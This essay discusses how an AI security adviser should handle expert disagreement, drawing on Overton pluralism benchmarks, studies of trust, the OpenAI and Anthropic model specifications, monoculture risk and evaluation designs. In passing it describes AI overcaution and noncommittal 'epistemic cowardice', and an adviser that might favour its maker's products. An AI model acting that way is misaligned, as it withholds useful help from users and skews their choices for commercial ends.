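Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, examines another difficulty: philosophers disagree about the equal-weight view itself. Under the view's own rule, someone who is certain of it and meets a peer who is certain it is false should become only 50% sure of it.

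Elga denies that the view requires suspending judgment about nearly everything that informed people dispute, and he extends it to advisers who are better or worse judges than oneself. But while suspending judgment about which horse won a race harms nobody, a user with half an hour to spend on security who can't decide where to start leaves every account unprotected.

An adviser can't recommend a midpoint between two opposite rankings, because the user has to do one thing first. If equal weighting leaves the password manager and two-step login tied, the adviser can choose on other grounds, such as which takes less time to set up. If the same first step wins under every weighting the experts would defend, the adviser doesn't need a tie-breaker.

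### Presenting every reasonable view

An adviser could report the disagreement instead of resolving it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls this *Overton pluralism*, after the political term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. It counts an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. The *Overton window* is the set of all reasonable answers, and a reply is Overton-pluralistic if it includes the whole set.

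Giving advice is one of the uses Sorensen and colleagues have in mind for models that present several views. Language models often give opinionated advice with great confidence, and this influences what people decide. Seeing several views could encourage people to deliberate, but it could also create false balance, in which a weak view looks as strong as a good one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, though they note that models struggled with this in 2024.

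Under their definition, advice can count as reasonable because it is popular among experts, even without evidence for it. If enough experts still supported changing passwords every 90 days, that advice would qualify even though the evidence is against it. An evaluator of security advice should therefore treat evidence and popularity as separate requirements.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how many views current models included. They recruited 1,208 people who matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three of 60 questions about politics and values, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight models represented their view. They also voted on statements by other participants, and the researchers used these votes to sort people into groups with distinct viewpoints. An answer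 covered a viewpoint if that group's average rating was at least 4:

score for a question = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints

On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only the call for stricter laws and a mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33. But 61% of participants held the first view and 5% the second, so weighting each by its popularity raises the score to 0.66. Across all the questions, the results were:

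| | Each viewpoint counts equally | Weighted by popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| An answer that covers one viewpoint | 0.169 | 0.524 (the largest viewpoint) |
| All viewpoints that at least one model covered | 0.687 | 0.768 |

The 0.169 implies roughly six viewpoints per question, and the models covered a little over two on average. Only DeepSeek V3 beat the weighted score for covering just the most popular view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within large groups may be noisier, which would make it harder for an answer to reach the average of 4.

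They also compared seven of the models' coverage with their results on an earlier test of political slant. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. With only seven models, chance could easily produce that correlation. Still, a bland answer can avoid offending either side while representing neither, so an evaluator shouldn't use neutrality as a measure of coverage.

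These questions deliberately required no special knowledge, so we can learn little from the scores about disputes among experts. *VITAL* (2025) is more relevant because it covers health. Prompting one model worked better there than ModPlural, which uses several models to represent different communities. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' answers with the claims people make in real discussions, and reports that models covered fewer views once the user had revealed their own. A user who mentions distrusting password managers might therefore hear less of the case for using them, although that user probably needs to hear it more than most people do.

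Coverage scores also depend on how researchers measure them. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), one score for an older method rose from 31.4 to 60.3 when the researchers replaced the model that checked whether an answer contained each view. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) warns that longer texts could inflate coverage. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that benchmarks record who judged each view reasonable, because those people determine what counts as full coverage.

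The bias towards length is a serious problem for security advice. In the 2014 survey, each of the six most popular items was named by at least one expert in seven. An adviser required to include every first step with that much support would give the user six places to start. A lower threshold would add more, leaving the user with the long list they were trying to avoid.

Whether the user should choose depends on what the experts disagree about. If one expert gives priority to preventing theft of money and another to preventing loss of photographs, users know which they would miss more, so the adviser should explain the choice and let them make it. But if the experts disagree about how often criminals reuse stolen passwords, the adviser should not leave the question to the user, even if doing so looks respectful, because the user has less information and is the person least able to settle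 it.

### How people react to expert disagreement

An adviser that reveals a disagreement may lose some of the user's trust. The psychologist Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested a milder admission, that a published figure was uncertain, in five experiments with 5,780 people. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly. It fell mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words rather than as a numerical range.

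News that experts contradict each other seems to do more harm than error ranges or probabilities do. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on science communication in 2020 and found that reports of disagreement among experts commonly had negative effects, while error ranges and probabilities usually had positive effects or none. In an experiment by Rebekah Nagler and colleagues, women who read news stories with more conflict about mammography were more confused and ambivalent about it.

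The kind of disagreement therefore matters, but these experiments don't separate validity disagreement, which is about whether advice works, from disagreement about which advice to follow first. Arguments about mammography are closer to validity disagreement, because they are largely about whether and when screening does more good than harm. People may worry much less when told "experts differ on which of these to do first, but recommend both" than when told "experts disagree about whether this works". Confusion about a news story also doesn't show what people would do next with their own email accounts.

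An evaluator could run a randomised trial to test whether mentioning expert disagreement makes people less likely to follow advice. Everyone would be advised to turn on two-step login, and half would also read that some experts would start with a password manager. If 50% of those who read only the recommendation turned on two-step login within a week, the trial would need about 1,560 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45% in the other group. It could also measure trust and confidence, to see whether people who become less sure of the advice still follow it.

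A test of how disclosing expert disagreement affects trust should run for a few months. Disclosure may lower trust at first but protect it later, when a colleague tells the user that they should have started with a password manager. A user who already knows that experts differ has less reason to conclude that the adviser was wrong.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Companies have begun to publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, which evaluators can compare with the five policies. The current version of OpenAI's description, the Model Spec, dates from October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to exercise good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation.

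Two of the five values in OpenAI's Model Spec apply directly to disputed advice. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty as including truthfulness about the model's uncertainty. Facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what the user wants.

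*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and raise these when appropriate. It should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually choose as a decision the user has already made.

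As a rough test, a security adviser should mention that experts are split if knowing this would change which step the user takes first, and can otherwise leave it out.

The 2025 version was more explicit about points of view. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said models should help users make their own best decisions and not steer them with an agenda. The headings Mowshowitz listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* included assuming an objective point of view, stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions when appropriate.

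Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), asks its model, Claude, to protect users' ability to reason for themselves, which includes offering balanced perspectives where relevant and being wary of promoting its own views. But according to a summary of the constitution, Claude should also be calibrated, meaning that its confidence should match the evidence, and should avoid "epistemic cowardice", or giving noncommittal answers to avoid controversy. The summary also quotes Anthropic as saying that being too cautious is as real a risk as being harmful.

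Both companies therefore want models to be honest about uncertainty and to leave decisions to users, but Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI relies more on rules to achieve this and Anthropic more on character and virtue. This difference affects evaluation, because an evaluator can check fairly easily whether an answer follows a rule such as "state your assumptions", but needs more judgment to tell whether a brief answer was cowardly.

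Principles this general still allow most of the five policies. An adviser could respect the user's agency by describing both views, or by giving one recommendation with a reason that the user can reject. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so a model can't learn from them what to do in hard cases. A useful example for either document would be a user who has half an hour and two sound first steps to choose from, with experts split on which is better.

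Users can settle part of this themselves. Mowshowitz notes that they can explicitly override the Spec's user-level principles, so if someone writes "just tell me one thing to do," the adviser should give one recommendation unless it has reason to think the step could be dangerous.

Evaluators also have to test how models behave, regardless of the behaviour prescribed in the documents. Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude, but says Claude's behaviour might not always match that vision.

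### The same first step for millions of people

When people ask different experts, some start with two-step login and others with a password manager. If they all ask the same AI adviser, they may all start with the same step. Sorensen et al. and Poole-Dayan et al. discuss this worry as *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decisions depend on one system and share its mistakes.

Suppose ten million people follow the advice, and choosing the worse first step leads to five extra takeovers per 1,000 people. Assume that the majority of experts has a 60% chance of being right about which step is better:

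| | Everyone follows the majority | 60% follow the majority, 40% the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Extra takeovers if the majority is right | 0 | 20,000 |
| Extra takeovers if the minority is right | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Average | 20,000 | 24,000 |

Uniform advice does slightly better on average but much worse in the bad case. Whether it is preferable depends on how much society minds a large, simultaneous failure. The table leaves out attackers, who would have more reason to target a weakness that ten million people shared.

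The second column corresponds to what Sorensen and colleagues call *distributional pluralism*, in which a model gives each answer as often as a chosen group of people would. This isn't clearly an improvement for an individual user, whose advice now depends on a random draw. Advising people according to their circumstances also produces variety, and each person gets a reason for their advice.

However, random variation would let the company learn which first step works better, if it told users about the variation and counted hijacked accounts afterwards. The comparison at the beginning, between hijacking rates of 5% and 4%, needed nearly 7,000 people per group. Few university researchers could run a study that large, but it would involve well under 1% of ten million users. An adviser with that many users could gather outcome evidence on a question that divides experts, provided that the experts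 consider both first steps safe.

### Commercial influence

A shared first step is more worrying if somebody profits from it. Models already recommend security products too readily, and NYU lists product marketing among the material they may reproduce instead of authoritative evidence. Nobody has to pay for this influence, because models learn from web pages that already contain the marketing.

The company behind the adviser may have interests too. University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* raises the question of how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to users comparing it with competitors. The same question arises when a company sells both an AI adviser and a password manager. Favouritism would be hard to notice when experts disagree about priorities, because an adviser that always put its maker's product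 first could point to experts who agree.

Ortloff and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rejected security advice because they thought it was marketing. Users could reject even a sound recommendation to use a password manager for this reason if the adviser names only one brand.

An evaluator can look for favouritism by asking advisers from several companies the same questions. Suppose one adviser recommends its maker's password manager in 40% of answers, while three competing advisers recommend that product in 15%. The 25-point gap doesn't prove bias, because the adviser may know its maker's products better, but the company should have to explain the gap. The adviser can reduce the problem by recommending a type of product, saying what to look for, and disclosing its maker's interest whenever it names one of that company's products.

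### Four requirements that an evaluator can test

Experts who would start with different steps could still agree on how an adviser should present its advice. This answer to the account question is one that both might accept:

"Turn on two-step login for your email first, because anyone who gets into that inbox can reset your other passwords. Some experts would start with a password manager, and you should too if your email already has two-step login. If someone you are afraid of can open your phone, talk to a helpline from another device before you change anything."

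It meets four requirements:

| Requirement | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Few items | Time ordinary users as they follow the whole answer |
| A reason for each item | Ask users to say when they could skip it |
| Disagreement disclosed when it would change the user's choice | Show users the other view and count how many change their first step |
| A stated condition for changing the advice | Ask again with the condition met |

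Evaluators should limit how long advice takes to follow rather than how many items it contains. They might require that most users finish the first step within ten minutes and everything else within half an hour, and allow more time in an emergency.

The reason an adviser gives for a step should name the danger the step prevents. Unlike "This improves your security," the reason "This stops a thief who has your password" helps a user decide what to do. For example, a user who has learned that someone used their unlocked laptop can see that the step addresses a different problem.

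To test whether an adviser should have disclosed a disagreement, the evaluator could give 200 people the answer without the other expert view, ask what they would do first, then show them that view and ask again. If four people change their minds, the omission did little harm, but if 60 do, it mattered to 30% of readers. The evaluator should choose the cut-off before seeing the results, and should also check whether the people who changed their minds had a reason that applied to them. An adviser should lose points for reporting disputes that change nobody's choice, since they only make the answer longer.

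The condition is the easiest part to check automatically, using paired questions like those described earlier. The user must also be able to tell whether it holds. Most people can find out whether their email asks for a code, but few can act on advice that changes "if your threat model includes targeted attacks".
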